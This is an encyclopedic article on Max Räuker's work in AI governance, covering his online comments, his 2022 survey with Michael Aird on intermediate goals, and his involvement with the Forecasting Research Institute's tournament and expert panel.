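# Max Räuker's writing on AI governance and longtermist research priorities

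## Who Max Räuker is and what he says about careers and community

Max Räuker works in AI governance, which covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. He is a Programs Manager at LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), where he manages research fellowships and research hiring for the team that covers the European Union. His main publication is a survey he ran with Michael Aird at the think tank Rethink Priorities, which asked specialists what goals AI governance should pursue. He also writes as "MaxRa" on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site about reasoning and AI, mostly in short comments under other people's posts.

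Those discussions rely on a few ideas. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members accept some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Longtermists consider it far worse than its immediate death toll because it also removes everything that would have come afterwards. Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many longtermists took up AI governance because they think transformative AI could cause such a catastrophe. AI governance also includes work outside that concern, such as regulating hiring software, but Räuker's survey covered the longtermist part.

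*Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of methods for studying what goes on inside neural networks (inner interpretability), is by Tilman Räuker and co-authors, not by Max.

### From cognitive science to AI policy

Max Räuker's staff page at LawAI lists his positions without years. He began in cognitive science research at TU Darmstadt in Germany. His Forum profile also lists a background in biology and gives his research subjects as metacognition (how people monitor their own thinking) and confidence judgements (how sure they are of their answers).

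Räuker wrote some of his LessWrong comments, which the site collects under *All of MaxRa's Comments + Replies*, while he was a student. In one thread Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, put the chance above 50% that reverse-engineering the algorithms of the neocortex would be the first route to artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Räuker found this "very plausible and big if true", but warned that he was probably biased as a cognitive science student. He asked whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus could take up the question, but wondered whether it would count if a company like DeepMind, which had computational neuroscientists on its staff, got there first. Byrnes agreed that this would be hard to pin down. Räuker also said that models of the brain like Byrnes's made him expect advanced AI sooner, because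 they gave him the sense of a maturing science. AI has moved fast since then, but mainly through large language models, which owe little to reverse-engineered cortex, so even if he was right to expect advanced AI sooner, his reason was wrong.

Nearly all his later jobs have involved choosing questions for a young field or finding people to work on them. At Rethink Priorities, he worked with Aird on the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which started from the premise that limited "strategic clarity" seemed to be a key bottleneck for longtermist work on AI governance, meaning that people wanted to help but did not know what to aim for. At Future Matters, a research and advisory organisation, he co-led another expert survey on gaps in AI governance. He was also a European Technology Policy Fellow with Talos, which prepares people for work on AI policy in Europe.

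He did more technical work as a scholar in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which describes itself as an independent research and educational initiative for emerging researchers. He worked there on technical AI governance. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel and colleagues define this as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI by identifying where intervention is needed, assessing whether a proposed measure would work, and designing mechanisms to enforce rules or reward compliance. For instance, a law that caps the computing power a company may use to train a model is of little use unless someone can measure that computing power.

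Before LawAI, he co-founded the *AI Policy Bulletin*, a magazine on policy and frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The civic technology directory civictech.guide lists it as active in *AI Policy Bulletin* (2025). Reletter's *AI Policy Bulletin Newsletter* counts 31 newsletter issues. One recent article in the magazine argues that middle powers, which rent frontier AI they neither own nor control, need strategic reserves. Another warns that time is running out for the EU's AI Act to influence law elsewhere.

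### What worries him, and how much of it is on record

Räuker writes in his Forum biography that he is "most worried about AI going badly for technical & coordination reasons". He doesn't explain the phrase there, but a technical failure usually means that developers cannot get a system to do reliably what they intend. A coordination failure usually means that companies or states each cut corners for fear of the others, although all would prefer to be more careful.

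He considered the second kind in two LessWrong exchanges. He asked what people in AI safety thought of the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that compares the problem of steering AI with that of steering markets. He wanted to know how far a solution to alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend) would resemble a well-regulated market among ever more competent companies. The person who replied was sceptical, arguing that anyone trying to improve capitalism has to treat people as black boxes, but AI researchers don't have to treat an AI that way, so they would give up good tools for nothing if they borrowed only the methods that work on markets. This answer is strong on the technical side but weaker on coordination, where the actors are companies and governments that nobody can retrain.

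The other exchange concerned "robust agent-agnostic processes", social patterns that continue regardless of which people or machines fill the roles. Räuker proposed an example from *The Narrow Corridor* by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that civil society wants to control the government and undermines it when it can't, that the government wants more power, and that successful societies stay in a narrow corridor where the two grow stronger together. Another user, tkgilbert, objected that the concept had more to do with markets and states than with individual liberty, and that the main concern should be market failure, and therefore antitrust law. Räuker answered that he thought Acemoglu and Robinson meant the influence of civil society in general, but conceded that the relation between state, society and markets was what the book had left him most unsure about. He offered the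 analogy tentatively and did not say what would play the part of civil society in a world of powerful AI.

Most of the evidence for his opinions is like this. His Forum profile counted 548 comments, but archived copies preserve only some of them, mostly without dates, so nobody could use them to reconstruct how his views developed. They are also quick reactions, and he introduces several with the word "spontaneously", so it would be unfair to treat any one of them as his considered position.

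### Growing a field

A few of Räuker's comments deal with how neglected subjects attract research. In a LessWrong thread, he questioned a statement about how much research people could generate on a problem that is not obvious. He thought that even such problems could get far more attention than AI safety was getting, doubted that catastrophic risks from AI were especially hard to see, and had "some hope" of finding ways to "turn money into relevant research". He did not name any, but fellowships, hiring rounds and surveys of what specialists think is missing, all of which feature in his own career, can turn a budget into research that somebody wants.

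Elsewhere on the site he discussed the claim that some ideas, such as evolution and plate tectonics, need many decades to win acceptance. He passed on a counterexample from a person in AI policy, that bias in machine learning had become more or less a consensus issue, which he guessed had taken about five years. Someone replied that ideas can spread fast (mathematicians often accept a new proof within months), but that this one had an advantage because people in universities and technology companies already felt good about finding and fighting bias. The example shows that a concern about AI can spread in a few years among people disposed to share it, but not whether people would be as receptive to worry about existential catastrophe. It is also weak evidence, because the remark is second-hand and the five years is a guess.

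He has also proposed a scheme of his own in a Forum post from about early 2022, *Idea: Red-teaming fellowships*. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for faults in a plan or argument. A fellowship built around it would give newcomers useful work while they learn and give the movement criticism it might not otherwise get.

### Preparing for criticism

Lizka (2023) published private resolutions on the Forum on 8 June 2023, in *Notes on how I want to handle criticism*, written for a public-facing role that drew a lot of negative feedback. They include putting a critic's point in its strongest form before changing one's mind, remembering that critics can be wrong, checking whether several critics reached their view independently, and leaving a harsh email until next week if necessary. Lizka worries that fear of criticism stops people from doing things they have good reason to do.

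Räuker replied the next day with what he called a "hack", which was to think of the worst cases beforehand. He suggested that people planning a project, or a life, consider four possibilities: the project is good in theory but they are the wrong people for it because they lack some skill or trait (he added "yet!"); the project might make things worse; the career they have put their energy into is far from the best one open to them; and they may have missed crucial considerations altogether. He expected this to make harsh criticism easier to take, with an inner response something like "Yeah good point, but also haha, I already kinda considered that".

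Someone who has never considered that they might be wrong for a job in effect gives this a probability near zero, so a critic who raises it seems to overturn everything at once. Someone who had already put it at, say, 15% can move to 30% and keep working while they look into it. Admitting in advance that a project might do harm also makes it easier to stop, because the person has less to defend when evidence of harm turns up. This matters in a field where people choose careers based on long chains of uncertain argument.

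The trick can go wrong, though, because people also say "I already considered that" when they have no intention of changing anything. One of the habits Lizka wanted to avoid was lumping a new criticism together with old, unconvincing ones and dismissing them all. The catch-all is the weakest item on the list, since it covers every possible objection and so prepares you for none in particular. A user called quinn pointed out in the same thread that some critics help you find a way forward and others only complain, but that a complaint can be a sound criticism that is just very hard to act on. The trick doesn't address this difficulty. Räuker claimed only that he thought it had helped him feel relaxed. It seems sensible as advice on staying calm, but one needs the rest of Lizka's list to decide which critics are right.

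### The Forum and the movement's centre

Räuker also commented on the EA Forum itself, where these exchanges take place. According to the Forum's own entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, it launched in 2014, with early posts from an older group blog, and is supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). During a debate about how centralised the movement was and ought to be, participants discussed giving the Forum a vaguer name, such as "Agora" or "Zephyr", so that outsiders would not think it spoke for all of effective altruism. They pointed to the Sierra Club as a group that nobody mistakes for the whole of environmentalism.

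Räuker was inclined towards the opposite view. He called the Forum "a decentralizing force for EA, where everyone can participate in central discussions". He thought the way to spread influence was to make the Forum more central relative to conversations inside CEA, and that a name like "Zephyr forum" would only make it less prominent.

Another participant replied that Räuker was confusing central functions, which many people use, with centralised control, which gives power to a few. The Forum is a central function, and CEA, which owns it, could exercise centralised control but in practice does not. Räuker seemed to want transparency and participation, but decentralised groups are often worse at both because so much of their communication is private. The reply seems right, but most of Räuker's point still holds. An open forum lets outsiders contest decisions that staff would otherwise settle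 among themselves, but it doesn't give them a vote or any say over money. One estimate in the same debate was that a single funder supplied around 70% of the money for building the movement.

In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) reported in June that CEA had less than one full-time engineer on the EA Forum, considerably fewer resources than in the past, and was moving it to a new codebase so that it could keep running whether or not those resources changed. The Forum depends on CEA's funding, and making it more central, as Räuker wished, would make a budget cut more harmful.

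### Summaries first

In an undated LessWrong comment, Räuker asked about encouraging writers to put a "TLDR" (a summary of a few lines) at the top of their posts. Readers could then see at once what a post was for and decide whether to go on, and writers would probably keep closer to their main points. He mentioned that Rethink Priorities stressed this a lot.

One person replied curtly that if a summary could replace the article, the writer should just write the summary. A better reply explained why you need both. A summary works for readers who already know the background and trust the author, and the full text is for everyone else. For example, someone who has measured the acceleration due to gravity can put 9.8 metres per second squared in the first line, but should still describe the experiment.

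*Using the "executive summary" style*, a Forum user's post on writing, also recommends putting key points first. It adds that policymakers and executives lack the context that regular readers have, and that a report looks more legitimate to them in a familiar format. This reason matters more in AI governance than on LessWrong. The *AI Policy Bulletin* is aimed at that audience, and recent issues of its newsletter open with a short bulleted summary.

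## The 2022 survey on goals for AI governance

Räuker's survey responded to a problem that Luke Muehlhauser described in 2021 in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose programmes include longtermist work, and the foundation had struggled to spend money on the subject as fast as it wanted to. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world held longtermist views, and far fewer also had the skills for AI governance. Most of the grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy for longtermism. To choose well among their projects, the foundation had to know which goals were worth pursuing, and Muehlhauser thought that it usually didn't. Research might have helped identify those goals, but he found it hard to define projects on this question for people who did not already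 think as longtermists do, so the shortage of longtermists limited this research too.

He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and reported "very little consensus" about which would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, which makes it hard to judge any policy that affects the pace, such as subsidies for making computer chips. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, wrote that he had weakly favoured these subsidies a year earlier but now weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner.

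Muehlhauser pointed out that a foundation can act without a consensus, but he took the disagreement among veterans as a sign that basic questions were still open. Räuker and Aird cited his argument as the reason for their survey. Asking many specialists the same questions shows how far they agree, but if they agree because they have all read the same few essays, their agreement is poor evidence that the questions are settled.

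### From broad aims to things one can fund

Räuker and Aird used "intermediate goal" to mean a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is more specific and actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk", but less so than a particular intervention. Their example from global health was "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines". The broad aim there might be fewer deaths from disease in poor countries, and an intervention might be a grant to one laboratory for one trial. People who share an aim can disagree about intermediate goals, as Muehlhauser's veterans did. In the malaria example, someone might share the aim but reject the vaccine goal, perhaps because bed nets would save more lives for the money. Someone else might accept the goal but think the laboratory is a bad choice.

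A "theory of victory" was a respondent's main high-level plan for how humanity could plausibly manage the arrival of transformative AI with long-lasting good outcomes. In the 2023 Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, Aird pictured a diagram with theories of victory at the top, intermediate goals in the middle and concrete actions at the bottom. In his approach, you weight each theory by how much of your effort it deserves, which isn't the same as its chance of success, since a plan might succeed without your help. You then score each goal by judging how much it would help or harm each theory, multiplying by the weights and adding up the results.

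Some goals do well under almost any weighting of the theories of victory. A way to track AI chips through hardware features would help both a control regime led by the United States and an international one, so a person undecided between the two has two reasons to want it. The October 2022 US restrictions on chip exports to China are harder to judge. Aird thought that they probably helped the American-led plan by keeping more AI research capacity in the West, and probably hurt the international plan by raising tension, though they might also give the United States more leverage in negotiations. He did not expect anyone to fill in all the numbers in the diagram, but it is still useful for locating disagreements. Two people who rate export controls differently may disagree about the controls' effects or may favor different theories, and these disagreements need different arguments to resolve.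 Ratings of goals alone would not show which kind of disagreement it was, so it was sensible to ask for theories of victory as well.

### The questions and the response

Open Philanthropy commissioned the project. Rethink Priorities reports that in October and November 2022, the researchers sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded. Respondents gave their theory of victory, said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and suggested further goals. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and said when they expected transformative AI.

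The question about funding suits a foundation, but it doesn't measure whether respondents think a goal is good. A respondent might think a goal is excellent but not want it funded, because enough people already work on it or because only a government could achieve it. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so they could approve of many, which is little help to a funder who can afford only ten.

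More than half of the people invited did not respond, which limits what anyone can conclude from the ratings. Suppose, hypothetically, that 64 of the 107 respondents (60%) backed a certain goal. Support among all 229 people invited would be 28% if the 122 nonrespondents all opposed it and 81% if they all backed it. Neither extreme is likely, but at least 51 nonrespondents would have to back the goal for it to have a majority of everyone invited. Fewer than that might well do so, because people who think the whole approach is misguided are less likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it or to approve of the goals it contains.

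### Results on request

Rethink Priorities announced the survey on the EA Forum on 17 March 2023 without the results. Readers had to request access to an online folder that held a summary, and the authors expected them to follow a policy on sharing what they read. Two days later the user gabriel_wagner asked why the summary was not in the post, and another user replied that a section of the report explained this. On 24 July Aird wrote that he had approved every request, generally within 24 hours, and had now opened the folder to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy still applied. His view of the risks and benefits had changed, and the folder had apparently reached the maximum number of people with individual access.

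In the podcast interview, Aird gave general reasons for caution about publishing. He worried that loud claims about how powerful AI could become might tempt more people to build it, and that AI risk might become a partisan issue. He also liked that researchers can look at their findings before deciding whom to tell. These concerns are real, but it is unclear how far they apply to a summary of colleagues' opinions. Since Aird approved every request, the procedure excluded only people who did not ask, and any protection came from the sharing policy. The reader's objection therefore seems fair, and Aird's later change mostly addressed it.

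The restriction probably also reduced the survey's influence. In July 2023, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues compiled a reading list on incident reporting, the practice of telling regulators or other companies about accidents with AI. They could quote the exact shares of experts who agreed that companies should do this in a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but they only linked to the relevant part of Räuker and Aird's survey.

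The announcement contains no ratings of the 53 goals, and the sharing policy covers the summary that does. Aird did discuss some findings in public, however. In the interview he named several theories of victory that had emerged from the survey or that he knew from elsewhere:

- An international regime monitors AI development and enforces limits on it, on the model of the treaties and agencies that deal with nuclear weapons.
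- The United States, probably with allies, uses its power to prevent unsafe development, for instance through export controls on AI hardware.
- The leading AI companies make safety a priority, coordinate with each other, and get their best practices adopted as industry standards and later as law.
- One company builds an AI that does what its operators intend and is just capable enough to end the period of greatest danger, perhaps by speeding up alignment research or helping to set up a treaty.
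- Humanity muddles through, with many imperfect safeguards and with institutions that adapt from year to year.

Aird listed these in no particular order and did not separate respondents' ideas from his own reading. He thought some of the plans could interfere with each other. For example, greater government awareness of AI risk would help a plan led by governments, but officials who do not understand the technology might lock in rules too early and undermine companies' efforts to find out what works.

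The respondents also put a 50% chance on transformative AI by roughly 2042. Aird contrasted this with a large survey of machine-learning researchers in general, who seemed to put the same chance on it happening by about 2060. Differences in method and definition may explain part of the gap, but the choice of respondents probably explains much of it. Räuker and Aird chose respondents for their knowledge of longtermist AI governance, and many people take up that work because they expect powerful AI fairly soon.

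The survey probably covered that group well. The best estimates Aird had seen were that only about 100 people worked professionally on AI governance out of concern about existential risk, and another 300 or so on technical safety, so 107 respondents would be a large share of the people the researchers could have asked. But people in a field this small constantly read and consult each other. Aird said that his own estimate of the risk from AI, about 25% over the next hundred years, rested mostly on deference to others. If many respondents also deferred to others, the survey collected far fewer than 107 independent judgements.

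### Whether a survey can find good goals

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has rejected surveys as a way to work out which intermediate goals are valuable. He would start from an end such as surviving AI and reason backwards to what it requires, look for faults in each idea, identify the main barriers, and gather information about the options. He would do this to discover valuable goals and obstacles that nobody had yet thought of. He accepts that surveys can serve a different purpose, creating common knowledge. Räuker and Aird were asking the question he had in mind, though his comment does not name their survey.

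He is mostly right about discovery, because ratings of 53 listed goals can't reveal a goal that is missing from the list. Räuker and Aird did ask for further suggestions, but a few lines at the end of a questionnaire can't replace weeks of careful argument. Averages also hide the quality of people's reasons. If a single respondent has noticed that a popular goal would backfire, the average rating barely changes.

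Räuker and Aird claimed less for the survey than this criticism assumes. They called it "one effort to increase strategic clarity" and hoped it would broaden the range of options people consider, help them decide how much to focus on each, and direct later research. A list of 53 goals is useful to someone who wants to reason in Wentworth's way, and Aird's diagram also works backwards from a good outcome to the steps that might produce it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a survey is worth the time it takes. Wentworth doubts that people who work full-time on AI strategy usually produce more of value than others do in a few evenings, and the survey took the time of 107 specialists as well as that of Räuker and Aird.

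The common knowledge that Wentworth mentions, where people know what others think and know that the others know it too, may be worth more than he suggests. In the interview, Aird explained why it matters by describing the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning people each consider an action that does its damage even if only one of them takes it, such as publishing a dangerous piece of information, most may correctly judge it harmful, but the most optimistic may go ahead anyway. Aird's remedy was to talk to other people first, particularly those who are worried. Published ratings would do some of this for a whole field at once, since anyone planning to pursue a goal could see whether many colleagues thought it harmful. People need to see the results and be free to discuss them for this to work, so the restricted release reduced a benefit of surveys that even Wentworth, a critic of the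 method, accepts.

The survey is valuable evidence of what longtermist specialists wanted in late 2022, but much weaker evidence that any of the goals they liked would reduce the risk.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just as the survey period ended. Under Rethink Priorities' post on LessWrong, a reader who was exploring AI governance called the list of goals and the responses a valuable compilation that had shown how much there was to do. A co-author replied that two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists and that it still worked as a "201 level" overview, for people who already know the basics. The co-author regretted, however, that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that had opened "various policy windows", times when governments are ready to act, and said that people reading it now might notice odd omissions.

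This affects the ratings more than the list. Support for funding a goal depends partly on whether it seems achievable, and a licence for training the most capable models could look hopeless in October 2022 and worth campaigning for six months later. Muehlhauser's own position changed in that time. In April 2023 he recalled his remark about the difficulty of choosing goals, added that "much has changed since then", and offered twelve tentative policy goals for the United States. They included licences for developing frontier models, security features on advanced chips, incident reporting and a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. He wrote that many people had been asking him for such ideas after recent advances in AI, and warned that none of the twelve had received enough scrutiny. In a footnote, he referred readers to Räuker and Aird's survey for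 more on intermediate goals. He worked at the foundation that paid for the survey and thought it worth recommending, but the footnote doesn't show that the ratings changed his mind.

In a comment on the Forum copy of Muehlhauser's post, Räuker passed on the economist Tyler Cowen's reaction to the list. Cowen could accept some of the proposals but thought that the one on chips amounted to "a complete surveillance society" where computers were concerned, and would drive activity underground. He admitted that he might have misunderstood it, and Muehlhauser had written only about cutting-edge chips. But a policy has to withstand such objections from people who don't share its supporters' fears, and a sample of longtermist specialists is a poor guide to how strong those objections will be.

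The author who replied on LessWrong thought a follow-up would "perhaps" come in a year or two. None seems to have appeared, and Rethink Priorities' *Publications* list for Räuker contains only the original survey. The survey he co-led at Future Matters also appears to have no public report.

GovAI's survey from the first half of 2023 is a useful comparison because its researchers released much more. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported that 51 of the 92 experts they approached had responded (55%). Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, such as assessing risks before releasing a model. On average, 85% agreed with each statement. The most disputed statement was that companies should not release models far more capable than any in existence, and only 16% disagreed with it. The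 researchers published the results and the data, apart from details that might identify people, and named the 33 participants who had given permission, including Muehlhauser. Aird had advised the researchers.

This level of agreement contrasts with Muehlhauser's account of veterans who could hardly agree on anything, but the questions were different. It is easy to say that a company should assess risks, and few people would disagree. It is harder to judge whether paying for a campaign to bring this about would do any good, and that question is closer to the one Räuker and Aird asked. The survey by Schuett and colleagues has the same weaknesses, since they also chose their experts deliberately and many did not respond, but outsiders can examine its figures.

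Later surveys drew more widely from outside the longtermist community. The 76 people surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) included some from universities, standards work and civil society groups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* describes its experts as split over where AI is heading but "nearly unanimous that no one is steering".

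Rethink Priorities later tried a method closer to Wentworth's. It commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects, and his review covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. He argued step by step from the danger of extinction to what a donor should fund, rather than polling people. He concluded that the field had plenty of research and too little advocacy, and recommended talking to policymakers about existential risk, drafting legislation, and two projects on how AI will treat animals. Readers can dispute each step of such an argument, which they can't do with an average rating. But the conclusions depend heavily on one person, who had three months, no background in policy, and by his own account only an hour for some topics that could have filled a doctorate. Dickens said he preferred strong recommendations that rest on particular beliefs to weak ones that everybody could accept.

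He also argued against waiting until specialists agree. Ideally, he wrote, a field would spend 10 to 20 years on research until a consensus formed and then campaign for it. But he cited forecasts that gave a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within five to ten years, and thought a consensus would probably come too late to be useful. The 2022 respondents expected to have more time, giving even odds of transformative AI by 2042. Even so, Aird thought at the time that some people should already act on their best guesses, because a treaty, for example, takes years to set up.

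## His views on expert surveys and forecasts

Räuker also took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, and in late 2025 he advised its organisers on their new panel of AI experts.

### Inside a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning to each other, and could earn money by persuading others. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.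 Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise reported that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

When a reader of the announcement asked why, Räuker was one of several participants who answered, offering "vague recollections". He had engaged less than he wanted because everything took longer than expected and he lost motivation. According to his notes, one initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, and at that pace forty questions would take 60 hours. He had to read up on unfamiliar fields, which he thought GPT-4 would have helped with, and he spent more time than others on making his notes legible. Many of the others' notes seemed hastily written and were hard to read. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the question and had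 only his own notes to go by. He felt no connection with any of his dozen or so teammates, most of whom had anonymous usernames.

Räuker suggested that experts stick to questions within their expertise, which would have given him a reason to work through their messy notes and ask them questions. He also wanted teams of about three to five people. Both ideas would probably have made people engage more, but they conflict somewhat, because a team of four might have only one person who knows about pandemics and nobody able to check that person's claims.

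One other participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, though that can't have been the problem in Räuker's team. If many people barely read each other's arguments, their failure to agree is weak evidence that good arguments can't change minds on these subjects. But the most active participants hardly changed their views either, so a lack of effort can explain only part of the result.

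Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more inclined to believe in high risks. Räuker replied that the tournament felt like a drag at points, but he kept going because he had made a commitment, strongly shared the motivations for having more forecasting, and wanted the money. He didn't list openness to unorthodox ideas as a reason, but his second reason could bias the sample in much the same way, because people who share the organisers' motives may also share their worries.

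### Numbers and cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and announced it on 10 November. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel surveys 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy every month, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Räuker liked the summaries of experts' reasons and encouraged the institute to lean more towards "identifying underlying cruxes as opposed to quantitative estimates". A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. Two experts might disagree by twenty years about when AI will do most office work because one expects AI to learn on the job soon and the other doesn't, which the average of their dates wouldn't show.

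He also doubted that experts were calibrated well enough to give "particularly informative timeline forecasts". Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if they give each of 100 events a 20% chance, about 20 should happen.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, asked what the advice meant in practice. Murphy thought cruxes and numbers were closely related, because a crux question has a high value of information, which can be measured. The institute had already tried to measure it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it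 would change their own estimates of that risk.

A simplified example shows why both estimates matter. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 5%. They think a huge AI disaster this year has a 1% chance of happening and would raise their estimate to 25%. They also think a big safety research programme has a 50% chance of failing, and their estimate would rise to 7% if it failed and fall to 3% if it didn't. The research programme is the better thing to ask about, even though the disaster would be more alarming. Learning the programme's outcome would move the estimate by two percentage points either way, while learning whether the disaster happened would move it by only about 0.4 points on average.

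For events up to 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Only eight people rated the questions, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The study supports Murphy's view that numbers can help identify cruxes, but it started by letting experts talk, which is what Räuker was asking for.

In his reply, Räuker generally agreed that the two belong together. He wrote that numerical questions about concrete events force experts to be specific and keep them from getting lost in a vague story. But he thought that experts aren't used to thinking in terms of cruxes and that the questions can miss important angles. He felt that expert surveys lacked open-ended prompts, such as one asking whether respondents had other considerations that would help with understanding the topic. His own survey with Aird had similarly invited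 further suggestions. Murphy pointed out that LEAP already asked for a written rationale with each forecast and suggested adding the prompt there. Räuker preferred a single optional question at the end.

By this point they disagreed about little. An optional question adds almost no burden and could collect thoughts that don't fit the other questions. But the panel had written 1.7 million words of rationales in its first three surveys, so there was already plenty of text.

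The panel's results strengthen the case for studying reasons. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts. Profession explained almost none of it, since only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups such as economists and computer scientists showed a significant difference, about as many as one would expect by chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reported an even wider split in an earlier project. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%, but those figures don't show what the groups would need to settle.

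Reports of survey results can also misstate what people were asked. The LEAP announcement at first said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario fitted best. Forum users objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability, since a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Murphy initially defended presenting the figures as probabilities, with an added qualification, but the institute had corrected the wording by 25 November.

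Räuker also wanted results presented in a "snack-sized" form, like those of the Chicago Booth panel of economists, which cover two or three questions per article, quote a handful of experts in full, and take him less than five minutes to read. Murphy said others had asked for this too. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 posts on the panel are fairly short, but they mostly summarise the rationales. Its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is closer to what he had in mind. In it, the forecaster compares self-driving cars to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with regulation city by city. Readers can test that explanation against what they know about cities, which they couldn't do with a percentage alone.

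### Forecasts about what a policy would do

Räuker also looked forward to the panel's surveys on risk, and proposed asking for conditional forecasts, which would estimate how likely an outcome is if a specific intervention is carried out. Funders and governments want to know how much a policy reduces risk, and these forecasts seem to provide that information.

Suppose experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6% if governments don't pass a licensing law and 4% if they do. It looks as if the law removes two percentage points of risk, but the same figures could come from a law that does nothing. Imagine that in some possible futures governments and companies are careful and the risk is 3%, while in others they are careless and it is 7%. Careful governments are more likely to pass the law, so let three-quarters of the futures with the law be careful ones, and only a quarter of the futures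 without it. The average risk is then:

- with the law, 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 7% = 4%
- without the law, 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 7% = 6%

The whole gap comes from differences between worlds that pass such laws and worlds that don't. The error can also go the other way. If governments pass such a law only after a frightening accident, the futures with the law will be more dangerous than those without it, and a law that works may look useless.

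Alexander (2026) discusses the same problem in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and considers a possible remedy, asking about more conditions at once. In the example, experts would compare careful futures with and without the law, then careless ones, and find no difference in either case. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Alexander thinks AI forecasters could cover them cheaply, but AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

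Murphy told Räuker that the Forecasting Research Institute mostly studied risks in separate projects, so that it could recruit people who knew each risk well, but would include some risk questions in LEAP, which it did in May and June 2026. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts are conditional on the speed of progress, which no government can simply choose. The fivefold gap may also partly reflect other differences between a fast world and a slow one, such as how intensely companies are competing.

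The Forecasting Research Institute has since come closer to what Räuker proposed. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models, with a white paper that includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. Conditional forecasts are a good idea as long as nobody reads the difference between two of them as the effect of the policy.

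### How the timelines have fared

Räuker's doubt about timelines is the easiest of his claims to test. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

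Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. For the experts, that works out to roughly a 40% chance by 2050. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a 26-year range that is little help to anyone deciding how soon a law has to be ready.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but some of the shorter-term forecasts already look inaccurate. The same survey included a question about a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of software task (in hours of human expert work) that AI can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

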